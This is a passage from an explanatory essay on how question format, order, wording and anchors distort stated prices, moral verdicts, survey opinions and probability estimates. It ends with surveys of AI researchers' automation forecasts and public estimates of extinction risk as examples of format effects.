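| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling | Computer | 79 | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying | Computer | 78 | −0.08 to −0.01 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first experiment | Digits or a card | 116 | 0.12 to 0.41 |

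Yoon and colleagues pooled their results with earlier ones and found that suggested numbers, or anchors, do affect what people say they would pay, though the size of the effect varies. The effect was stronger when the anchors were prices people would plausibly pay. If hardly anyone would pay more than $20 for a book, it makes little difference whether the first question mentions $50 or $80.

By contrast, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, found no clear effect from a random price. They had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, and decide whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that amount. People with high rolls then asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also pooled 83 results from 19 studies that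 used real payments. Anchors affected prices where people might have thought the number told them something about the product, but had no effect where the number was obviously random. They concluded that anchoring happens because people are too quick to treat a number as information, and not simply because they have just seen it.

This explanation would reconcile much of the evidence. In an earlier study by Chapman and Johnson, a third of the participants thought their social security digits were informative. But the "obviously random" group in the pooled analysis contains only five results, four from Fudenberg's team and one from Amsterdam. Ioannidis and colleagues placed the drawn cards in the other group because the instructions didn't rule out a connection with the true price. Anyone who considers a card from a shuffled deck obviously random would have to count those results against this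 explanation.

A much larger review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, supports part of their conclusion. It combines 2,601 effect sizes from every kind of numerical judgment. The average effect is 0.83, and it remains large after correction for publication bias. Anchoring appears to be weaker or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake. The social security experiment had both features, so it is a poor guide to the usual strength of anchoring. A more typical and more worrying case is a survey that suggests a figure people could take for a hint.

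### The order of the dilemmas

Moral philosophers may have deeper convictions about the trolley problem than people have about the price of a keyboard. In one version, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. Many people accept switching the trolley but reject pushing the person. One justification is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use a person's death as a means to a good end than to cause it as a side effect.

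Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of dilemmas like these to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. Those who saw the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two actions as equally bad. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. The same was true for pairs of cases about harmful acts and omissions, and about moral luck, where two people behave equally recklessly but only one does harm.

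Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked the philosophers about the general principles behind the cases, and the order of the earlier dilemmas affected these answers too. The philosophers probably wanted to be consistent. Someone who has condemned pushing finds it awkward to approve of switching, which kills the same number of people, so she condemns both. She then has less reason to endorse a principle that separates them. Someone who approves of switching first can still condemn pushing, using the doctrine of double effect to justify the difference. As with the wine prices, the first answer could have gone either way, and later answers fit it.

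The difference between the two groups of philosophers is hard to defend as the result of comparing cases, even if moral reasoning works that way and a good comparison ought to change your mind. Both groups had seen the same two cases by the time they judged the principle, so the comparison should have led them to the same judgment.

Some philosophers may still have settled views despite the shift. If the share of people who treat two cases alike is 20 percentage points higher in one order than in the other, at least a fifth of people would have answered differently in the other order, but the other four-fifths may have firm views. We can't tell from an average who is in which group.

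### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Economists use contingent valuation to put a price on things that nobody sells, such as a clean coastline, by asking people what they would pay to protect them. The method became intensely disputed after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when large damage claims could depend on such answers. In 1992, Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

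Taken literally, the first 2,000 birds are worth $40 per thousand, and the next 198,000 are worth about 4 cents per thousand. Kahneman had already found something similar in Toronto, where people said they would pay only slightly more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one small part of the province. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argued in 1999 that people answer by picturing something, such as a single bird soaked in oil, and give a dollar figure that expresses how strongly they feel about it. The image doesn't include the number of birds. Kahneman and Knetsch had suggested earlier that people are paying for the satisfaction of having helped, and would pay about the same amount whatever the size of the problem. Under either explanation, the answer expresses a real feeling but doesn't measure how much people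 value 200,000 birds.

Advocates of contingent valuation blame poor surveys. Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that the bird questionnaire also described the numbers of birds as shares of the whole population, ranging from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%". A reader who attended to the percentages would reasonably have seen all three losses as small. In most of the more than thirty studies Carson reviewed in 1997, people offered significantly more money for more of the good. The amounts need not rise in proportion, because people have limited budgets and may value a second protected lake less than the first.

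Critics such as Diamond and Hausman reply that "significantly more" is too weak a test, because an increase can be detectable and still far too small. They want the amounts to add up, so that what people would pay for one lake, plus what they would pay for a second once they have the first, equals what they would pay for both. Hanemann and Carson give reason not to treat the bird study as typical, but their points don't show that the dollar amounts in better surveys are right.

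Letting each person compare several quantities makes survey answers more orderly, but the amounts can still be arbitrary. People judge many things differently side by side. Ariely and colleagues cite an experiment with two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. The first did better when people judged the candidates separately, but people preferred the second when they compared the two, because they could then see that 1,000 jobs was not many. In the noise experiment, each person's prices for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of noise rise sensibly with the length, but the level of all three can still depend on the anchor.

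Anchoring can also affect contingent valuation directly, because many surveys begin by asking whether people would pay a particular amount. In 1998, Green and colleagues asked this about a program to save 50,000 seabirds from oil spills, and a higher first amount led people to then state a higher maximum.

### Does it help to know the subject?

These effects vary widely in size. At the average effect in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a person shown a high anchor will give a higher number than a person shown a low anchor about 72% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The figure is about 57% for the Bologna noise experiment and 52% for the die rolls in Amsterdam. These conversions assume that the answers follow a bell curve. The effect in the disease problem lies between these extremes and has been replicated in large studies. Scope insensitivity can be severe, but it varies too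 much between surveys for a single figure to be informative. Order effects on moral judgment are well established for trolley cases, but there is much less evidence about everyday moral questions.

Familiarity with something should make people's valuations of it harder to sway, because someone who already has a view has less need to build one. For prices, familiarity seems to help a little. When people could treat the anchor as information, Ioannidis and colleagues found somewhat larger effects for unfamiliar things, such as unpleasant noises, than for ordinary goods, though the difference was only marginally significant. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, found that anchors had more influence on the wages demanded for a task by people with less education and less experience of paid work.

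But familiar goods aren't immune. In a third experiment by Yoon's team, some students first had to recall what they had paid for similar products, and the random numbers still affected their prices. In Amsterdam, where the die had no effect, people went on to trade the wine with one another, and their prices then moved towards those of the others in their group. Wine is familiar to most people, and their sense of what a bottle was worth to them was still open to revision. (They may also have been learning what it cost in the shops.)

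Familiarity with a moral problem gives even less protection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers again in 2015, using trolley cases and a version of the disease problem. Order and wording affected answers just as much among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, called themselves experts on it, or reported having had a stable opinion beforehand. Making people wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects either. However, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five biases in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022) and found that ethicists did a little better than laypeople on some of them.

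People who buy wine or work for a wage get some feedback, because they find out whether they regret the price they accepted, but a philosopher can discuss trolley problems for thirty years without learning that a verdict was wrong. That may be why experience helps a little with prices and hardly at all with moral verdicts, though no experiment here compared the two directly. In the 2015 study, asking people whether they already had a firm opinion did not identify those whose answers would stay the same, so it isn't an easy way to tell which answers to trust.

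## Do people report opinions they do not hold, and can reporting create them?

Opinion surveys often ask people about policies they have barely considered. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many of their answers do not reflect opinions they hold.

### Thirteen people in twenty

Converse used a survey in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 65% of them took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins. Their party loyalty was far steadier.

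Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third answers about as well as their second answers did. People can change their minds in two years, but if their views had drifted gradually, the first answers should have predicted the third much less well. For example, if the correlation were 0.3 between the first and second answers and also between the second and third, it would be roughly 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, between the first and third.

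He could think of only one plausible process that would produce this: some people hold a fixed view and give it every time, while everyone else answers at random. People who answer at random are as likely to match their first answer after four years as after two. If a share f of people have fixed views and the rest match their first answer half the time, then f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.65, so f is 30%.

This "black and white" model almost perfectly fitted the question of whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electrical power. Converse estimated that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion about it. The model fitted the other questions less well, which he put down to a small third group who had truly changed their minds. People who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on it, so he concluded that the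 questions worked well enough for people who cared.

If Converse is right, repeating a question is a weak way to find the people with real views. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a one in four chance of giving the same answer in all three interviews. If 20% of people have fixed views and the other 80% answer at random, a quarter of that 80%, or another 20% of everyone interviewed, will look just as consistent by luck.

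### A law that does not exist

A more direct test for non-attitudes is to ask about something nobody can have a view on. George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati invented a Public Affairs Act and asked people for their opinion of it. Interviewers accepted "don't know" as an answer but did not offer it. In one experiment, according to HuffPost, 24% gave an opinion, but only 4% did when the question included the option "haven't thought much about this issue".

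The polling company YouGov later repeated the exercise in Britain, as Jones describes in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* In that poll, 9% of people wanted to repeal the Act and 9% wanted to keep it. Men were twice as likely as women to have an opinion.

*Fictitious issues revisited* presents evidence that people do not answer at random, even though random answers would produce an even split. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on an invented issue, especially if the interviewer had just asked about their interest. People who knew more about politics were less likely to give one. The study concludes that people work out what the question probably means, then answer in line with their party loyalties and current political debates.

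A woman who distrusts the government might favour repealing a "Public Affairs Act" because the name sounds like official meddling. Her distrust may be decades old and stable. Her answer reflects that distrust, but readers of the published table will see an opinion about a law.

Pollsters rarely ask about imaginary laws, but they do ask about real ones that few people understand. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* describes experiments on the USA Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. Support varied greatly with the wording and the response options, because people who knew little about the Act looked for clues in the question about how to answer. Offering a "haven't thought much about this" option may not help much, since many people have heard of the Act and feel they ought to have a view.

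### Vague minds or vague questions?

*Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, a working paper by Zaller and Feldman (1987), describes the dispute that followed Converse as a disagreement over whether the vagueness lay in respondents' minds, as he had argued, or in the survey questions, as his main critic argued.

That critic was Christopher Achen. If everyone has a fixed view but reports it with some random error, because a phrase like "fewer government services" can mean many things, successive answers will correlate only weakly. The correlation will be just as weak over four years as over two, since the error is fresh each time. The pattern that led Converse to conclude that people were answering as if by coin toss therefore fits an electorate with settled opinions equally well. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated the error in Converse's data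 and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to the questions.

Achen also weakened Converse's comparison between voters and congressmen, which had made voters look bad. Converse thought that eighteen in twenty congressmen would stay on the same side of an issue after two years, but he had not interviewed them more than once. He inferred the figure from how well their answers matched their votes. Achen noted that Converse had also revised the questions for the politicians, who found the simple versions hard to answer.

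If random error is the problem, averaging should fix it. When k questions measure the same thing equally well and their errors are independent, an average of them has a correlation between interviews of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation for a single question. With r = 0.3 and ten questions, the result is 3/3.7, or 0.81. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder averaged survey questions in this way in 2008. They argued that stable opinions are widespread, at least in what Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) call "broad 'issue domains'". *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* reaches a similar conclusion from surveys in the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, using a statistical model that separates preferences from error. It found stability among politically unsophisticated people too.

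The restriction to broad domains matters because a stable average is good evidence that someone leans left but poor evidence that she has an opinion on any particular question, such as electrical power. A left-leaning voter who has real views on three of ten economic questions and tosses a coin for the other seven will give 6.5 left-wing answers on average, and her right-leaning counterpart will give 3.5. That gap will show up in interview after interview, even though seven of each voter's ten answers are random.

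Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018) attributed about a seventh of the variation in answers on prominent American issues to a single left-right dimension, three-sevenths to stable preferences that a person's ideology would not predict, and the remaining three-sevenths to instability. So people do hold many stable opinions on particular questions. But the method does not show how much of the instability fits Converse's explanation and how much fits Achen's. Stanley Feldman pointed out in *Measuring Issue Preferences* that three interviews are not enough to show this either.

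If vague questions make answers unstable, they should affect everyone, whereas Converse expected a sharp divide between people who follow an issue and people who don't. Achen found only slight differences between people, which favours his view that the questions are at fault. But Feldman and Zaller later measured political awareness with knowledge tests and, in separate data sets, found less random variation in the answers of better-informed people. Everyone was asked the same questions, so the wording can't be the only cause.

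### The teacher who changed sides

In May 1987, an interviewer asked a teacher whether the American government should provide more services or fewer. The teacher emphatically favored more, because schools were in crisis and needed money. A month later, the same teacher did not mention schools and wanted cuts because government had grown too big.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, use this case to argue that both earlier explanations are mistaken about how people hold opinions. The teacher had opinions and understood the question. But most people, they argue, do not have one overall attitude to each issue. Instead, they have many considerations, or reasons for favouring one side or the other, and these often conflict. When someone asks a question, a few considerations come to mind, partly by chance and partly because something has recently brought them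 up. People answer by averaging those few.

Under this model, answers can be unstable and still mean something. Suppose 80% of a person's considerations favour more services, and he answers from whichever one comes to mind first. The probability that he gives the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, which is close to Converse's thirteen in twenty (65%). If five considerations come to mind and he goes with the majority, the probability rises to about 89%. This would explain why people who think about politics a lot give steadier answers.

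Researchers looked for conflicting considerations by asking several hundred people to talk about three policy questions in two interviews a month apart. Among those who talked just after answering, people whose comments all pointed the same way in both interviews gave the same answer both times about 90% of the time. People whose comments were evenly balanced did so only a little more than half the time, but there were at most 11 of them for any question. Comments from a single interview barely predicted whether a person's answer would stay the same. The teacher sounded certain in both May and June, so asking "are you sure?" would not have helped.

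The model also explains order effects better than its rivals do. During the Cold War, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured. If the first question brings fairness to mind, people will use it to answer the second, whereas neither coin tossing nor random error can move a whole group in one direction. In 1989, Tourangeau and colleagues found that such effects averaged 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered important, and found no effect among everyone else.

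In the same interviews, 38% of the least politically aware people gave no opinion when the question let them say they had no interest in the issue. Only 4% gave no opinion when the question had no such option and the interviewer first asked them to talk about the issue. Almost everyone who talked first had something relevant to say. Offering a "don't know" option removes non-attitudes, but it may also remove people who have real concerns and little confidence.

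Zaller and Feldman's last prediction, that people who stopped to think before answering would retrieve more considerations and so give steadier answers, failed. Well-informed people's answers became more consistent with their ideology, but no steadier over time. Less-informed people's answers seemed to become less steady, though this may be because the lack of a "no interest" option kept more people without firm views in the sample. Timothy Wilson's experiments suggest another possible explanation. Asking people for the reasons behind their attitudes made their stated attitudes a worse guide to what they later did. People may focus on reasons that are easy to put into words and overlook feelings that are hard to express.

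### Twice in one survey

Real changes of mind are hard to rule out when interviews are two years apart, so Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked the same question twice in a single survey, with a few similar questions in between. None of the 9,472 people who took earlier surveys of this kind mentioned seeing a question twice. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

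That figure alone can't show which explanation is right. It would result if 46% of people answered by coin toss and the rest never changed their answers, or if everyone gave their usual answer 87% of the time. So Jenke and King ran experiments. They rewrote four questions from a major election survey to remove known faults, but the changes in stability were too small to distinguish from zero. They then put an identical lead-in question before both versions so that the same considerations would be fresh in people's minds each time, and this also made almost no difference.

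Their explanation is that human decisions are partly random, even when people know what they want. In one test, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote in races for four separate offices. Always choosing A gives the best odds, but 45% did not do this.

| Explanation | Why answers change | What should make them steadier |
|---|---|---|
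| Converse | Many people have no view | Counting only people who care about the issue |
| Achen | The questions are vague | Clearer questions, or averages of several |
| Zaller and Feldman | Different considerations come to mind | Considerations that all point one way |
| Jenke and King | People decide partly at random | Options that differ more, but only somewhat |

The new results count against Achen more than against Zaller and Feldman, whose model already assumes that what comes to mind is partly a matter of chance. Jenke and King accept that this chance could be one source of the randomness. Most of their surveys asked people to compare two invented options, such as candidates with randomly chosen ages and policies. People don't have settled views of invented candidates, so 23% may be too high for questions about abortion or taxes. A voter who splits her votes between two candidates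 she knows nothing about may also just be hedging.

### Defending an answer you never gave

Answering a question may change something about a person as well as report it. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden published an experiment that gave reason to suspect this. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen.

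People caught no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting those they only said afterwards that they had suspected. Many justified their choice by citing features of the face they had not chosen. One man said he had made his choice because he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

In a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, people rated their agreement with moral statements on a clipboard. As they turned the pages, a hidden strip of glue lifted away two of the statements to reveal their opposites. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer on at least one statement.

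During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, the researchers also altered people's answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions. People noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted a summary that placed them in the opposite coalition. When asked again how they would vote, about one in ten switched coalitions. The study's headline figure of 48% open to switching includes people who were undecided from the start.

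Someone who doesn't notice that their answer was swapped may still have held a view. People reasonably trust a form in their own handwriting over their memory of ticking it, and they may be too polite to accuse a researcher of cheating. But because people also justify the swapped answers, a fluent justification is weak evidence that someone held the view before.

What matters more is whether the false answer lasts. Strandberg and colleagues tested this in 2018 with two experiments on political attitudes, involving 140 and 232 people. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had shifted towards the answers they had never given. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also had to argue for the altered answer than among those who had only confirmed it. This comparison is the most telling part, because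 people who let a false answer pass probably held weaker views to begin with, and weak views drift anyway. (Annotators who have to write a justification for each choice are in a similar position to the people who argued.)

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Psychologists had long believed that ordinary, honest choices also change preferences. In 1956, Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two to take home, and rate them all again. The second time, they rated the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation was that giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, and people relieve the discomfort by deciding that what they gave up wasn't so good.

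In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for a lamp, but each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. One time in four, she rates both products 5, and an experimenter who wants to give her a difficult choice will pick such a pair. She takes the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates the products again, they get 6 and 4 on average, so the gap has grown by two points even though her liking for each is the same as before.

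Her choice here revealed which product she already preferred, but it didn't cause the gap. Chen and Risen checked this by having some people rate the products twice before choosing. The second ratings still moved towards the products people later chose. For half a century, researchers had counted this movement as part of the effect of choosing.

Experiments that correct for this problem still find that choosing affects preferences. Enisman and colleagues pooled 43 such studies in 2021 and found an effect size of 0.40, between small and medium. Sharot and colleagues avoided the problem in another way in 2010. They told people they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up too briefly to read, but the screen showed only meaningless symbols. Such a choice can't reveal an existing preference, yet people later gave higher ratings to the destination they believed they had chosen.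 The ratings did not rise when a computer made the choice.

So choosing an option can create a small part of the preference that the choice appears to reveal. These studies mostly use options that people rated about equally, and they don't show that one choice can overturn a strong preference. But a small effect matters more when the options are nearly equal and people could easily have chosen the other one first.

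### Does asking change what people do?

Asking people a question may also change how they act, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Shortly before the 1984 American election, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues asked students whether they expected to vote. About 87% of them voted, compared with 62% of students who were not asked. The groups were tiny, however, and when Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated the experiment in 2003 with more than a thousand voters, they found no increase in turnout.

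Across many behaviours, asking people about a behaviour makes them slightly more likely to do it. Three reviews from 2015 and 2016 found effect sizes of 0.09 for health behaviours such as exercise and screening, and 0.14 and 0.24 for wider collections of studies. If half of the people who aren't asked do something, these figures mean that roughly 54%, 56% or 60% of those who are asked will do it. Even the lowest figure may be too high, because the review of health studies found signs of publication bias.

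It is also unclear how much of this comes from new intentions. Someone who says she will give blood next month may have formed the plan as she answered, or she may have long intended to donate and the question reminded her to book an appointment.

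## What goes wrong when beliefs are stated as probabilities?

A pollster who asks people whether they expect a recession gets a yes or a no. If she asks for a probability, she also learns how sure they are, and she can check whether their answers are consistent. For example, if exactly one of four things will happen, the probabilities a person gives them must add up to 100%. When they don't, the way the question was asked has probably affected the answers, and we can tell this without knowing how sure anyone really is.

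Most people seldom put numbers on their beliefs. When asked for a probability, they have to turn a vague feeling of confidence into a percentage, and the form of the question influences how they do it.

### When 50 means "no idea"

In the 1990s, several surveys asked people to estimate the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and surprisingly many people answered 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess 50s to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which some people use to say that they have no idea. The excess appeared when people could write any number, but vanished when they chose from a scale with marked options.

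People who answer 50% to mean "I don't know" can badly distort a group's average. Suppose 80 people in 100 think a risk is 5%, and the other 20, who have no idea, answer 50%. The average is 14%, almost three times what anyone with a view believes, though the median is still 5%. In *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) looked at redistributing the excess 50s among the other numbers. That may improve the estimate for a whole group, but it assigns a probability to people who were trying to say they didn't have one.

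Other people do have a belief but report it in round numbers. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Manski and Molinari found strong evidence of this in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. They inferred how coarsely each person rounds from that person's answers to many questions. If someone answers everything with 0, 50 or 100, their 50 could mean anything from 25 to 75. A 50 from someone who uses all the multiples of ten probably means something between 45 and 55.

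Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found that people's rounding habits stayed quite stable between 2002 and 2014. About half gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. So someone who distinguishes 2% from 4% may still answer 50% for anything near the middle. Rounding makes the record of a belief less precise but doesn't create a belief the person didn't have, and researchers who know someone's rounding habits can allow for them.

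### The categories on the page

What is the probability that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week? What is the probability that the hottest day of next week will be Sunday? Both questions have the same answer. But the first suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hottest or that it won't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Someone who knows nothing about the weather might start from one half in the first case and one seventh in the second.

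Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested such pairs in 2003. In one experiment, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged how likely the candidate was to get the job. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested one for each applicant. Ding and Feldman reported a replication with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. They found the effect again in most scenarios, though weaker. They found no consistent effect on a choice between a risky bet and a safer option, whereas in the original study 23% took the bet under one wording and 11% under the other.

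In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Robert Clemen found the same pull towards equal shares when people assign probabilities to a list of categories. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The pull was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it still affected leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes designing such questions.

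In a simple model, the probability a person states is a weighted average of their belief and an equal share for each option listed. Suppose a voter thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, and that belief has a weight of 0.7. If the form offers "wins" and "loses", she says 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50, or 57%. If it lists six candidates by name, the equal share is only 16.7%, and she says 47%. The longer list lowers her answer by ten points, although her belief is the same.

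Spelling out what a category contains can also raise the probability people give it. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which averaged 50%. For the other half, the list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. These doctors gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group, although the patient's symptoms were the same.

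The extra names may have reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked, in which case the longer list gave them useful help. Memory can't explain the researchers' next result. They told 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv about a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack, and asked each of them for the probability of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
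| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The doctors would have known that a patient might live for five years, but they seem to have given too much weight to whichever outcome they were asked about and too little to the alternatives not mentioned in the question.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain this in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that each description has some amount of support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A, as opposed to B, is then

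P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose someone gives each of three outcomes a support of 2 when it is named. Any two of them together should have a support of 4, but they get only 3 when grouped as "anything else". The judged probability of each outcome is then 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, and the three add up to 120%. With only two outcomes, the formula always gives a total of 100%.

The doctors might instead have taken the question as a hint that the outcome was a serious possibility. If so, people should also overrate whichever of two outcomes they are asked about. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this with 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that the heart attack patient would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, close to the 100% that support theory predicts.

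The same team also found that mentioning more possible diagnoses changed what people recommended. They described a woman with fever and a headache to 148 students, and mentioned either sinusitis alone or sinusitis alongside four more serious conditions. A brain scan was recommended by 20% of the students who saw only sinusitis mentioned, compared with 32% of those who saw the longer list.

### Ranges that are too narrow

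People can give a range instead of a probability. An 80% interval for the year of Mozart's birth is a range that someone thinks has an 80% chance of containing that year. Over many questions, about 80% of such ranges should contain the truth, but usually far fewer do. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) report in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* that sometimes only half of even 90% intervals contain the truth.

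How overconfident people look depends partly on how the question is asked. You can ask someone directly for an 80% interval for a date, or you can ask for a year that she is 90% sure is too early and then for one that she is 90% sure is too late. The second method also gives an 80% interval, because it leaves a 10% chance at each end. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite a study in which the direct intervals contained the truth 39% of the time and the intervals built from two answers contained it 57% of the time.

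Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman reported in 2004 that asking for the two ends of an interval separately reduces overconfidence. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes their explanation, which is that separate questions work like asking people to consider the opposite view, because people have to come up with more than one estimate. Mandelkern and his co-author conclude more broadly that the usual interval questions exaggerate how overconfident people are. They are right that 39% is a poor measure of overconfidence. But the format cannot be the whole problem, because 57% is still well short of 80%.

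Soll, Palley and colleagues looked for the rest of it in three experiments on topics such as commuting times and house prices. Someone who has to guess the commute of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia faces two kinds of uncertainty. Commutes differ from worker to worker, and she may not know what is typical there. Suppose commutes in the city have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and her uncertainty about the average has a standard deviation of 15. Her forecast should then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²), or 25 minutes.

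People in the experiments allowed fairly well for the differences between cases, but they did not widen their forecasts enough to cover their own ignorance. They were aware of that ignorance but did not know how to express it in the format. So a narrow range is weak evidence that the person who drew it feels sure.

### When will machines do every job?

Surveys of AI researchers show how these problems can affect widely quoted forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Some forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do them better and more cheaply than people.

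An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, there is no occupation left that they can't do, so the second milestone can't come later than the first. But the researchers put it many decades later, and their colleagues did the same when the survey team repeated the questions for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024):

| Year of survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of all occupations being automatable | Gap |
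|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so these forecasts are outdated, but the gap between them is still instructive. In the 2023 survey, people considered four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) before forecasting when all occupations would be automated. Support theory implies that an event seems less likely once someone spells out the alternatives to it. Picturing a surgeon at work gives people a concrete example of how full automation might fail to arrive, whereas "every task" brings no particular obstacle to mind. This explanation fits the later forecasts for occupations than for tasks, though the survey did not test it. Some people may also have been thinking about when employers would use the machines, despite an instruction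 to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The surveys also varied the form of the answer. Some researchers named the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and others gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, reported that in 2016 the first group gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of machines doing every task. The second group gave a median probability of 30% that this would happen within 40 years. If both groups held the same beliefs, that figure should have been 50%.

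The published dates combine answers in both forms, so they depend partly on how many people the team assigned to each. Changes between surveys are safer to interpret, provided that the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for all occupations moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. The team tested this among people who had named years for given probabilities and found a statistically significant shift (p = 0.005). This suggests that researchers' views had changed, even if few of them had either date in mind.

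### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

Format can matter far more when an event seems very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity and also surveyed 912 college graduates. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among the graduates, 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% for graduates, 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

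The institute then gave members of the same public sample some examples of low-probability events and had them state their answers as "1 in X" odds. The median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million.

The new figure is 750,000 times smaller. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million deaths on average, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. A government that accepted the first figure would make extinction one of its main concerns, but if it accepted the second, it might reasonably spend more on road safety than on preventing extinction.

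The comparison doesn't show which number is closer to what people think. On a percentage scale, someone who considers extinction very unlikely may write 1 or 5 because those small numbers come to mind easily. Reading about very rare events first may anchor them to a lower answer. The institute changed the examples and the units together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Most people in the survey probably already believed that extinction is unlikely, and made up a number when asked.

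Experts and superforecasters may be harder to sway, since many experts had views on extinction before the tournament and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% suggests that they did not limit themselves to whole percentages. But the comparison covered only the public, so we can only guess how far experts and superforecasters would have moved.

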